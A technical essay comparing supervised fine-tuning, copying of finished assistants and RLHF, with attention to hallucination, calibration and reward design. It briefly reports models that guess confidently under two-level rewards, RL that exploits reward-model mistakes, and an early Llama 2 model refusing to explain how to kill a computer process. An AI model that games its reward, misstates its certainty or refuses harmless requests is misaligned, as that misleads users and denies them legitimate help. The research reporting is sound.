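The first model supports Schulman's diagnosis, and the second is evidence against the idea that only RL can fix the problem. The third is the most relevant to copying a finished assistant, because ChatGPT's admissions of ignorance reflect gaps in its own knowledge, not the student model's.

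Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their set of half known and half unknown facts. After 50 passes, the model trained on the original answers got about 39 of every 100 test questions right and 61 wrong. The model trained on the changed answers got 34 right and 21 wrong, and declined to answer 44. So relabelling lost between four and five right answers and avoided 40 wrong ones, without any RL. It also removed most of the damage from long training, since accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% both at the early stopping point and after 50 passes.

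### What InstructGPT's figures measured

The figures that troubled Goldberg's commenter are averages over three model sizes, from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. The first row covers tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains all the facts.

| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing invented material (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |

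The announcement gives 17% for InstructGPT where the paper gives 21%, but SFT does better than either figure. Another commenter replied that the averages mislead. They read the paper's appendix as showing that SFT has the advantage only in the largest model, and that this advantage is smaller than RLHF's lead in following instructions. That reading is hard to reconcile with the averages, because if the three model sizes contributed equally, an advantage found only in the largest would have to be about 28 points.

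A better defence of Schulman is that the first row does not test the argument, because Goldberg had excluded tasks of this kind from it. The result still shows a fault in RLHF, which can make a model less faithful to its prompt than it was after SFT. Length may partly explain the result. A separate test of toxic language led Ouyang and colleagues to suspect that their SFT model sometimes gave very short or degenerate answers. If it did so here too, its answers had less room for invention.

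The order is reversed in the second row, which comes from questions that a model must answer from memory. SFT barely changed GPT-3's score, while RLHF nearly doubled it. This isn't strong evidence for Schulman, because TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions. A model that repeats one has probably read it many times, so it isn't guessing to fill a gap. Neither row shows what either model did when asked for a fact it had never seen.

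Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward "epistemic humility", and RLHF did teach the model to express doubt. When the prompt allowed "I have no comment", the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more often confidently wrong. But the RLHF model sometimes expressed doubt in the wrong place. InstructGPT said nobody could accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, attributed one to "some experts", and only then mentioned that there was no hard evidence for them. The raters had rewarded hedging in general, regardless of what the model knew.

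### Does the preference step spoil calibration?

Schulman's remedy relies on a model having some estimate of whether it is right. Post-training may damage this estimate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The same post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, so a model can become more accurate while its confidence becomes a less reliable sign of whether it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general pattern and attributes it partly to developers optimising what they measure, which usually doesn't include calibration.

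*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the effects of SFT and preference training on calibration by comparing three models from one family: Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. Comparing only a base model and a finished assistant can't show which step harmed calibration. The paper measures confidence by meaning, so differently worded answers with the same content count together. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

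The paper explains this by the loss. Suppose the evidence available to a model leaves two possible answers to a question, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. In next-token training, expected loss is lowest when the model gives the answers those same probabilities. If the model is instead rewarded for being right, its expected reward is highest when it always gives the first answer, which makes it look certain of something that is true 60% of the time. DPO's loss also has no term that keeps the model's probabilities at the true frequencies.

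This doesn't make the SFT version honest, as the birthday example showed. SFT can preserve information about uncertainty without teaching the model to act on it. A preference step could teach that, but in the Mistral family it damaged the information.

Part of the damage may come from the chat format. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so nobody could separate its effect from that of training. The paper finds that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on who appears to be speaking, and changing the prompt could reduce it.

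### Reward models guess too

Even a well-chosen reward can be assigned wrongly, because the reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model with gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, and found that they guess just as assistants do. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers rated unfamiliar answers as correct whether they were or not, and one whose unfamiliar examples were all incorrect rated them as incorrect.

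Overrating an answer does more damage than underrating it, because RL will then encourage the assistant to make claims that the reward model can't check. Kang and colleagues showed this with short biographies and plot summaries. They trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model they used throughout. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of answers, adding 2 points for each true statement and deducting 3 for each false one. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. The one trained on Llama's answers did not, because most of what Llama writes about subjects it doesn't know is false, so the reward model learned to give such claims low scores.

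| Share of statements that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on the base model's answers | 64% | 80% |

Both RL models started from the SFT model and used the same prompts, so RL improved accuracy in both cases. The choice of reward data made a further large difference. The best model made at least as many true statements as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, largely by leaving out detail on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The RL model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right, though it was a television show.

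The problem Schulman describes with copied answers can also arise with copied judgements. If a developer runs RL but trains the reward model on a stronger assistant's answers, the reward model may learn to approve claims it cannot check.

### Rewarding the model for declining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the main remedies. They trained two small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Their method gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A second version also gives −1 for declining.

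Both versions use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer in a group is "I don't know" and the rest are wrong. With two reward levels, every answer scores −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With three levels, "I don't know" scores above the average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, and "I don't know" can become less likely.

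These are the averages for Llama over the four test sets, when it had to answer from memory.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, relabelled in the same way | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
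| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| RL, two reward levels | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, three reward levels | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

As Schulman predicted, SFT on correct answers made the model stop declining to answer, and its share of wrong answers rose by 22 points. Its share of right answers also fell, which resembles Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a model can lose facts it had learned.

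RL with two reward levels also stopped the model from declining to answer. It produced the most right answers of any method, but more wrong answers than the model gave without further training. This is consistent with a proof by Kalai and colleagues that abstaining never raises the expected score under this kind of marking. RLHF did little better. It cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG, the dataset used in training, but increased them on each of the other three datasets.

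With three levels, wrong answers fell to 20.5% and the model kept nearly all its right answers. Relabelled SFT also cut wrong answers sharply, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Qwen was wrong about as often after relabelled SFT (11.3%) as after RL (12.9%), but the contrast in accuracy was starker, with 9.8% of answers right after SFT and 18.6% after RL. SFT taught Qwen to decline questions, including many it could have answered.

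The way Wei and colleagues chose the labels puts SFT at somewhat of a disadvantage. They drew 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong, so a question the model got right even once kept its factual answer. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below a half. Requiring a higher success rate to keep the factual answer might have reduced Llama's remaining errors, but it would hardly have helped Qwen, which was already declining 79% of the questions.

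Fixed labels can also go out of date, because the model's knowledge shifts during training. Wei and colleagues added their labels to the three-level reward, so that declining an unknown question earned a full point. When Llama had retrieved documents to work from, the change lowered its average score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the labels had become outdated. RL draws new answers throughout training, so its signal reflects what the model can currently do.

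The largest difference appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training. Llama solved 83.0% of them before training and 84.6% after RL with three levels. After relabelled SFT it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%, because copying the labels had taught it to say "I don't know" to almost any question. But SFT on bare answers, without relabelling, also lowered its score, to 16.3%, while SFT on the model's own reasoning left it at 79.5%. Much of the collapse may therefore come from training the model to answer without working through the problem, which a developer can avoid while still using SFT.

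Both assistants were already instruction-tuned when these experiments began, so the results compare further SFT with further RL, not two ways of training a base model. Language models graded the answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. Wei and colleagues repeated the CRAG test with three different judges, and their method came first each time.

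They also varied the reward for declining, again with retrieved documents. By the threshold formula given earlier, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining should make the model answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG it declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions, and gave wrong answers to 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. Right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%. The developer can therefore choose a balance between wrong answers and declined questions, and RL will move the model towards it.

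The reward therefore matters more than the choice of RL over SFT. Llama answered 63% of questions wrongly after RL with one reward and 20% after RL with the other, and relabelled SFT fell between the two. Schulman's mechanism is real, but how much it harms a copy depends on how long the copy trains on facts it doesn't know and whether anyone changes those answers to match what it knows. RL can repair that harm if its reward penalizes a confident error more than an admission of ignorance. The RLHF that produced InstructGPT didn't guarantee that its reward would do this.

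## Is there any barrier in principle to copying an RLHF-trained model?

So far, copying has gone wrong mainly because the student lacked facts that its teacher had. If both models store the same facts, recorded answers can in principle pass on what the teacher learned from RLHF. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and an ideal copier could reproduce it from samples alone. A real copier can still fall short because its data is limited, because its capacity is sometimes limited, or because it writes long answers one token at a time.

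### The distribution that RLHF aims for

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective (expected reward minus the KL penalty) is a sum over every answer *y* that the model could write:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)$ is the same as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

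The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't usually add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

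*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the prior updated on that evidence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits the solution itself to earlier papers from 2010, 2017 (with Schulman as lead author) and 2018.

Take a prompt with only three possible answers, and set β to 1.

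| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.15, and dividing it by that total gives the last column. C has the highest reward and its probability more than triples, but B is still slightly more likely because it started out three times as likely as C. The starting distribution scores 0.50 on the objective, and the final one scores 0.77. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 2.30, for a score of −0.30.

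A smaller β weakens the penalty. At β = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, and with no penalty the best model always answers C. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of it, in the form of repetitive and less fluent text, in tasks from translation to writing code.

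Reversing the formula gives the difference in reward between any two answers, which is β times the difference in $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That logarithm is 0.23 for B and −0.77 for A, so the difference is 1, which matches B's lead in reward. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this relationship. It also means that anyone who reproduces the final probabilities exactly, and knows the starting ones, has all the information about which answers the reward favoured.

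### Why an ideal copy would lose nothing

The solution $\pi^*$ is an ordinary distribution over answers. If a student trains on samples from it, the average cloning loss for one prompt is

$$-\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{a constant}$$

and this is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. In the example, the student would see A, B and C in 28%, 38% and 34% of the recorded answers and would learn to produce them at those rates. It would never need to see a reward.

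In practice, RLHF may not reach $\pi^*$. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point, and the exact solution probably doesn't hold for training that stops early. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would also change the solution. The argument holds in either case, because the trained model still assigns probabilities to answers, and cloning doesn't require those probabilities to be optimal.

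Some evidence suggests that a model can reach the target without RL. Korbak and colleagues cite a method called Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model towards a target distribution using a divergence of the same form as the cloning loss, and which gets results comparable to RL with a KL penalty. But this divergence averages over answers drawn from the target. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls computing it directly untenable, because a language model has too many possible answers to add up. A developer who has only a reward model can't easily draw answers from the target. Someone copying a finished assistant can, because RLHF has already done the difficult search and the assistant writes answers on request.

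Copying faces no barrier in principle if the student has unlimited samples, the prompts are the right ones, and some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher. If the teacher is an RLHF-trained version of the student's own base model, the last condition holds automatically, because the teacher's parameters are one such setting. The student can also already write the teacher's answers, because RLHF with the usual KL penalty only reweights what the reference model might have written. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) notes that an answer with zero starting probability still has zero probability at the optimum.

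### Behaviour that the samples miss

Suppose a teacher has some useful habit that appears on one prompt in a thousand, such as warning about a particular drug interaction. If someone collects its answers to 1,000 random prompts, the chance that none of them shows the habit is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and even then a single example may not teach the habit. Collecting more prompts doesn't help if they come from a different source where the habit never appears.

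The loss would also be easy to overlook. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a student that fails completely on one prompt in a thousand and matches its teacher everywhere else loses at most 0.001 on average. A preference win rate would hardly change. RLHF has a similar weakness, since it can only reward a habit on prompts that call for it, but copying adds a second round of sampling, in which the student can miss habits that the teacher did learn.

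Goldberg also argues from learning theory that demonstrations are a weak way to teach. A demonstrator controls everything the learner sees, so a hostile or careless one can leave out important examples and let the learner settle on a wrong rule. A learner that can try out its own guesses and get feedback on them is much harder to mislead. For example, an early Llama 2 model refused to explain how to kill a computer process. Its training examples of refusing violent requests fit both the intended rule and the rule "refuse if the request mentions killing". A model that tried refusing the harmless question and got feedback would learn that the refusal was wrong.

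This assumes that the guesses are marked correctly, and as the last section showed, reward models sometimes mark them wrongly. Goldberg also treats it as a supporting argument, because careless demonstration may or may not be a problem in practice. Someone who thinks of the harmless question could add it to the demonstrations. Cloning also supplies some negative feedback, because probabilities add up to 1, so raising the recorded answer's probability lowers that of every other answer. But it does this directly only for prompts in the dataset, and it doesn't distinguish a terrible alternative from one that is as good as the recorded answer.

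A learner also gains little from treating all of its own answers as bad. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of SPIN, a method that marks each recorded answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. The paper proves that the variant's average update is identical to that of SFT. The variant pushes down every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it, and these pushes cancel out because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Negative feedback helps only if it penalizes some of the model's answers more than others.

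*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) constructs a case in which testing has an unlimited advantage over learning from recordings. One situation would reveal which of two experts the learner is copying, but neither expert ever enters it, so it never appears in the recordings. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the expert after a few attempts, while one that only has recordings may need many recordings. The paper describes the example as somewhat contrived. But it shows that the advantage comes from choosing an informative test, because a learner that only asked the expert for corrections as it went along did no better than one that learned from recordings.

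### A student too small for its teacher

When a student can't reproduce everything its teacher does, it has to give something up, and cloning and RLHF give up different things. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it matters which distribution comes first. Write $p$ for the target and $q$ for the student:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

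Cloning minimises the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's answers. If the teacher sometimes gives an answer that the student almost never would, the loss is large, and it grows without bound as the student's probability for that answer goes to zero. The student therefore learns to cover everything the teacher does. The RLHF objective minimises the reverse KL to $\pi^*$, as the last line of the derivation showed. This averages over the student's own answers, so an answer the student never gives adds nothing to the sum. *TMPO* (2026), a paper about training diffusion models, calls these two tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

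Suppose a teacher has two good ways of answering a question and uses each 49.5% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it muddles the two together. A small student can't learn that pattern. It can only be broad, giving all three answers equally often, or narrow, giving one good answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%.

| | Good answer 1 | Muddle | Good answer 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
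|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Broad student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Cloning would select the broad student, which muddles a third of its answers, while training on the reverse KL would select the narrow one, which muddles 1%. A judge who saw one answer at a time would clearly prefer the narrow student, though it has lost half of what its teacher could do. RLHF is therefore better if a match is judged on single answers, but worse if the student must reproduce the teacher's whole range.

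The forward KL does come with a guarantee about that range. By Pinsker's inequality, if the forward KL is below δ, the student's probability for any answer differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. At a divergence of 0.02, that is ten percentage points. If the student can match its teacher exactly, both directions of KL have the same optimum, because both are zero only when the student matches the teacher.

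### Do small errors grow over a long answer?

A student trains on text its teacher wrote, but when it answers a question, it continues its own text. One wrong token can lead to text unlike any it saw in training, where another mistake is more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound this way when a learner copies recorded actions. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. Without compounding, the difference would be about $T\varepsilon$.

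*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the exact expected number of mistakes for one sequence-prediction problem. An error rate of one in a thousand after correct text leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if every step followed correct text, and about 284 in 1,000 steps. In many problems, mistakes grow linearly with the number of steps if the learner acts during training and the expert labels the situations it gets into.

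For years, the main theoretical objection to cloning was the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given and derives the worst possible loss from it. Foster and colleagues showed that this objection depends on how one measures error. The log loss used in SFT adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so minimizing it fits the probability of the whole answer. The chance that student and teacher differ somewhere in an answer is the same whether one follows the teacher's text or the student's, because the two texts are identical up to the first difference. If the student matches the teacher's entire answer 99% of the time, its average score can fall below the teacher's by at most 1% of the range of scores, however long the answers are.

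For a teacher that always gives the same answer to a prompt, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the student's shortfall is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the range of possible scores for a whole answer, |Π| is the number of different models the student could become, and *n* is the number of recorded answers. The length of an answer doesn't appear. The result requires that one of those possible models is the teacher. To stay independent of length, it also needs a student that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and a score whose range doesn't grow as answers get longer. A reward model that gives one bounded score per answer fits that description.

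Language models usually sample their answers, so copying them takes more recordings. The main part of the shortfall shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. This part also grows with the variance of the teacher's results, so an RLHF-trained model that has narrowed to a few consistent answers should be easier to copy than one that varies a lot.

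Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections during training can't beat cloning in every case, though it can help in some. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is very complicated and its second is simple. A learner that only has recordings must learn the complicated move, but one that can ask what to do next can make a poor first move and learn how to correct it. Feedback on how good each move is can help even more, since choosing a good move may be far easier than reproducing the expert's pattern of choices.

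Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walker and an Atari game, giving the student the same network design as the expert. Longer episodes didn't significantly widen the performance gap between student and expert in either. The gap did grow with length in a language task, where a model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task itself, since tracking more brackets takes a more complex expert. Long chatbot answers may be harder to copy for the same reason, even if errors don't compound.

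### When no setting of the student matches the teacher

This changes when a small student copies a large model. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study students that can't represent their teacher, and give distillation into a weaker model as an example. They find that next-token training can then produce a student that is worse than the best one available by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the answer.

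Suppose, for example, that a teacher answers in English 9,999 times out of 10,000 and entirely in French the rest of the time. The student can't keep track of which language it started in, so it chooses the language afresh for each token. The best such student would never use French, and would be wrong once in 10,000 answers. But its cloning loss would be infinite if it gave French zero probability, because the teacher sometimes uses French. The loss is lowest when each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being French, and about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers would then contain at least one stray French token.

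Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to find a student close to the best, whatever their length, but the known method requires too much computation to be practical. They also prove that any loss that adds up errors token by token has the same weakness, including the losses in methods that query the teacher on the student's own text. For a simplified class of language models, no efficient algorithm can do much better, assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography.

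These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much a typical small student loses. They also concern matching the teacher's distribution, which isn't the goal of RL. In the French example, a reward for answering in the user's language would lead directly to the student that never uses French. The usual remedy for compounding errors in robotics also doesn't work as well for language models. Swamy and colleagues point out that a driver can learn to steer back onto the road, while a language model can only add tokens to what it has already written.

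The student's capacity therefore matters more than the length of the answers. A student can match an RLHF-trained version of its own base model, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee can apply. If the teacher is much larger, the student can't match it, and long answers may widen the gap.

### Why should judging first help?

Developers find that RLHF usually works better than training the assistant directly on human comparisons, as DPO does. This remains puzzling because the reward model in RLHF learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and no new human judgement is added when it scores the language model's new answers. Information can only be lost between the comparisons and the reward model, and again between the reward model and the assistant.

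Swamy and colleagues first prove that, in an idealised setting, training a reward model and then using RL produces the same language model as training directly on the same comparisons. Any language model defines a rule for scoring answers, by the log-probability it gives them. Suppose that reward models and language models can express exactly the same set of scoring rules. Training either one on the comparisons then finds the same best-fitting rule, since the data and the options are identical. RL with that rule as its reward, and with a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty, produces the language model whose log-probabilities follow the rule, which is the model that direct training already found. They prove a similar result for RLHF with a reference model and DPO.

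They then tested this in practice by training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. They trained one group of models on these pairs with ordinary DPO. For the other group, the SFT model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst. The reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same human comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on new summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher.

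The evidence went against several obvious explanations. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings, so a better training algorithm wasn't the reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely improved the results, so the amount of data wasn't the reason either. The finished DPO model improved further when the procedure was repeated on it with new summaries, without more human data.

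They favour explaining this by a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one. They illustrate this with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through walls, while walking it requires knowing the right direction in every cell. A language model's task is like walking the route, because its probability for each token has to account for everything that could follow, whereas a reward model scores the finished answer. If training tends to find simple rules first, a reward model can become a good judge from relatively few comparisons. RL then searches only among assistants that would do well under some simple judge, while DPO searches among all possible assistants, including many that fit the comparisons by accident.

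This makes a prediction that Swamy and colleagues could test. If judging is as hard as writing, the advantage should disappear. They tried it in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. Training on new summaries raised the win rate by about 1 point.
- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording follows a particular human-written one. To apply it, a judge must in effect know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Training on new summaries brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO brought a slight one, so there was still room to improve.

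A reward model much smaller than the summariser also picked out good summaries about as well as one the summariser's size, which fits the idea that summaries are simple to judge. Swamy and colleagues found less evidence against their explanation than against the others, but they don't claim to have proved it.

The advantage of RL may be larger for bigger models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains models on tasks without checkable answers, using comparisons between their outputs as the reward. The trained models beat their base models 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. But these figures compare RL with no further training, so cloning might show a similar trend.

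### What the gap means for a copy

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of using human preferences, which differs from cloning a finished assistant. In cloning, the teacher's training has already completed the search that the reward model guided, and the teacher's answers show the result. The student still has to learn to write from examples, which by their argument takes more data than learning to judge. But teacher answers cost much less than human comparisons, so a copier can collect far more of them.

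With unlimited data, the advantage of judging first should vanish, because the examples would show the right thing to write in every situation. It is unclear how close anyone gets to that point. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of their comparisons, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points, which suggests that even the full dataset was far too small. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a study of reasoning tasks in which methods that use a verifier widened their lead over those that don't as training data and test-time computing increased.

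On a narrower task, a modest number of demonstrations was nearly enough. In a pilot for *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), SFT on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised a model's score on a hard test set from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL from the base model left the score almost unchanged, at 0.314. In the full experiment, adding 60 steps of RL after SFT brought no detectable improvement on familiar problems (0.22 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model mostly repeated the same mistake each time it tried a problem, so RL had few better attempts to reinforce, though a longer run might have found more.

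Demonstrations may also contain a reward signal that a copier can use. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is a special case of a method for inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour, so a cloned model implicitly assigns a reward to every token. They extracted this reward and used it for RL, and the resulting models consistently beat the cloned ones at following instructions. The demonstrations evidently contained information that cloning alone had not used, and a copier could recover some of it without seeing the teacher's reward model.

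## With the same base model and prompts, which method yields the assistant that judges prefer?

The size of the gap in practice depends on how much data each method gets and who supplies it, so it can't be determined from theory alone. To measure it, researchers have trained the same base model in several ways and asked judges to choose between the resulting answers. Training on preferences beat copying when people supplied the preferences. But when GPT-4 could supply either answers or preferences, copying its answers worked at least as well as training on its preferences. Newer models copy far more answers before preference training begins, and they still improve with that training.

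### Human demonstrations against human preferences

People preferred the answers of WebGPT's RL version to those of its cloned version 58% of the time. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the cloned version, people preferred that answer to a single cloned answer 68% of the time and to a human demonstrator's answer 56% of the time. The cloned version learned from about 6,000 demonstrations, and the reward model, which was also used to train the RL version, learned from about 16,000 comparisons.

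Much of RL's initial lead disappeared when Nakano and colleagues tuned two settings of the cloned model, the number of training passes and the randomness of its sampling. They chose these settings using human evaluations and reward model scores, so human preferences influenced the cloned model too. Comparing RL with a badly tuned clone would overstate what RL adds.

More demonstrations would also have helped, since each doubling raised the cloned model's reward score by about 0.13. The RL model's 58% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.32, or about two and a half doublings. If that trend continued beyond the available data, cloning would match the RL model at roughly 34,000 demonstrations and the best of 64 at more than 300,000. On that trend, using the comparisons for RL helped about as much as 28,000 extra demonstrations would have, and matching the gain from using them to select answers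 would have taken far more.

Combining RL with selection added little to selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better than RL. For example, a model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and evaluate what it found afterwards, and RL is more prone to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Human preferences after copying an OpenAI model

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared more methods on a single base model, LLaMA 7B. The prompts and answers came from the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca. Every preference method started from the same model, produced by SFT on 10,000 of these examples. That model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 prompts, and crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair. For PPO, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the assistant on 20,000 further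 prompts.

For each of 805 test instructions, judges compared each model's answer with one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO. Davinci003 also wrote Alpaca's training answers, so the SFT rows below compare a model trained to copy Davinci003 with Davinci003 itself.

| Training of LLaMA 7B | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| SFT on 10,000 answers | 44.3% | 36.7% |
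| SFT on 52,000 answers | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| More SFT, on the preferred answer of each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| More SFT, on the model's own best-of-*n* answers | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| No more training, but best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

The simulated judges are language models with 13 different prompts. For the results in their column, training also used simulated choices instead of human ones. The standard error is about 1.7 points for most entries.

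With human judges, SFT accounts for 38 of the 49 points between the base model and the PPO model. The SFT model was six points short of an even match with Davinci003, the model it copied, and further training with PPO took it past Davinci003. People liked the model trained on 52,000 examples no better than the one trained on 10,000, even though the larger set included Davinci003's answers to the prompts that the preference methods used.

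Training the model on its own better answers didn't help either. SFT on the preferred answer of each pair, which Dubois and colleagues call binary FeedME, did worse than stopping after the first SFT. This was a weaker filter than OpenAI's FeedME, which kept only model answers with the top rating, because the better of two ordinary answers is often still ordinary.

Selecting the best of many answers is a much stronger filter, but SFT on the selected answers kept only part of the benefit. With human judges, the gain was 1.4 points from this training and 6.4 from repeating the selection for every question. With simulated judges, the gains were 5.2 and 8.3. Dubois and colleagues conclude that training a model to retain the benefit of selection isn't straightforward, which may be why more complex methods such as PPO are useful.

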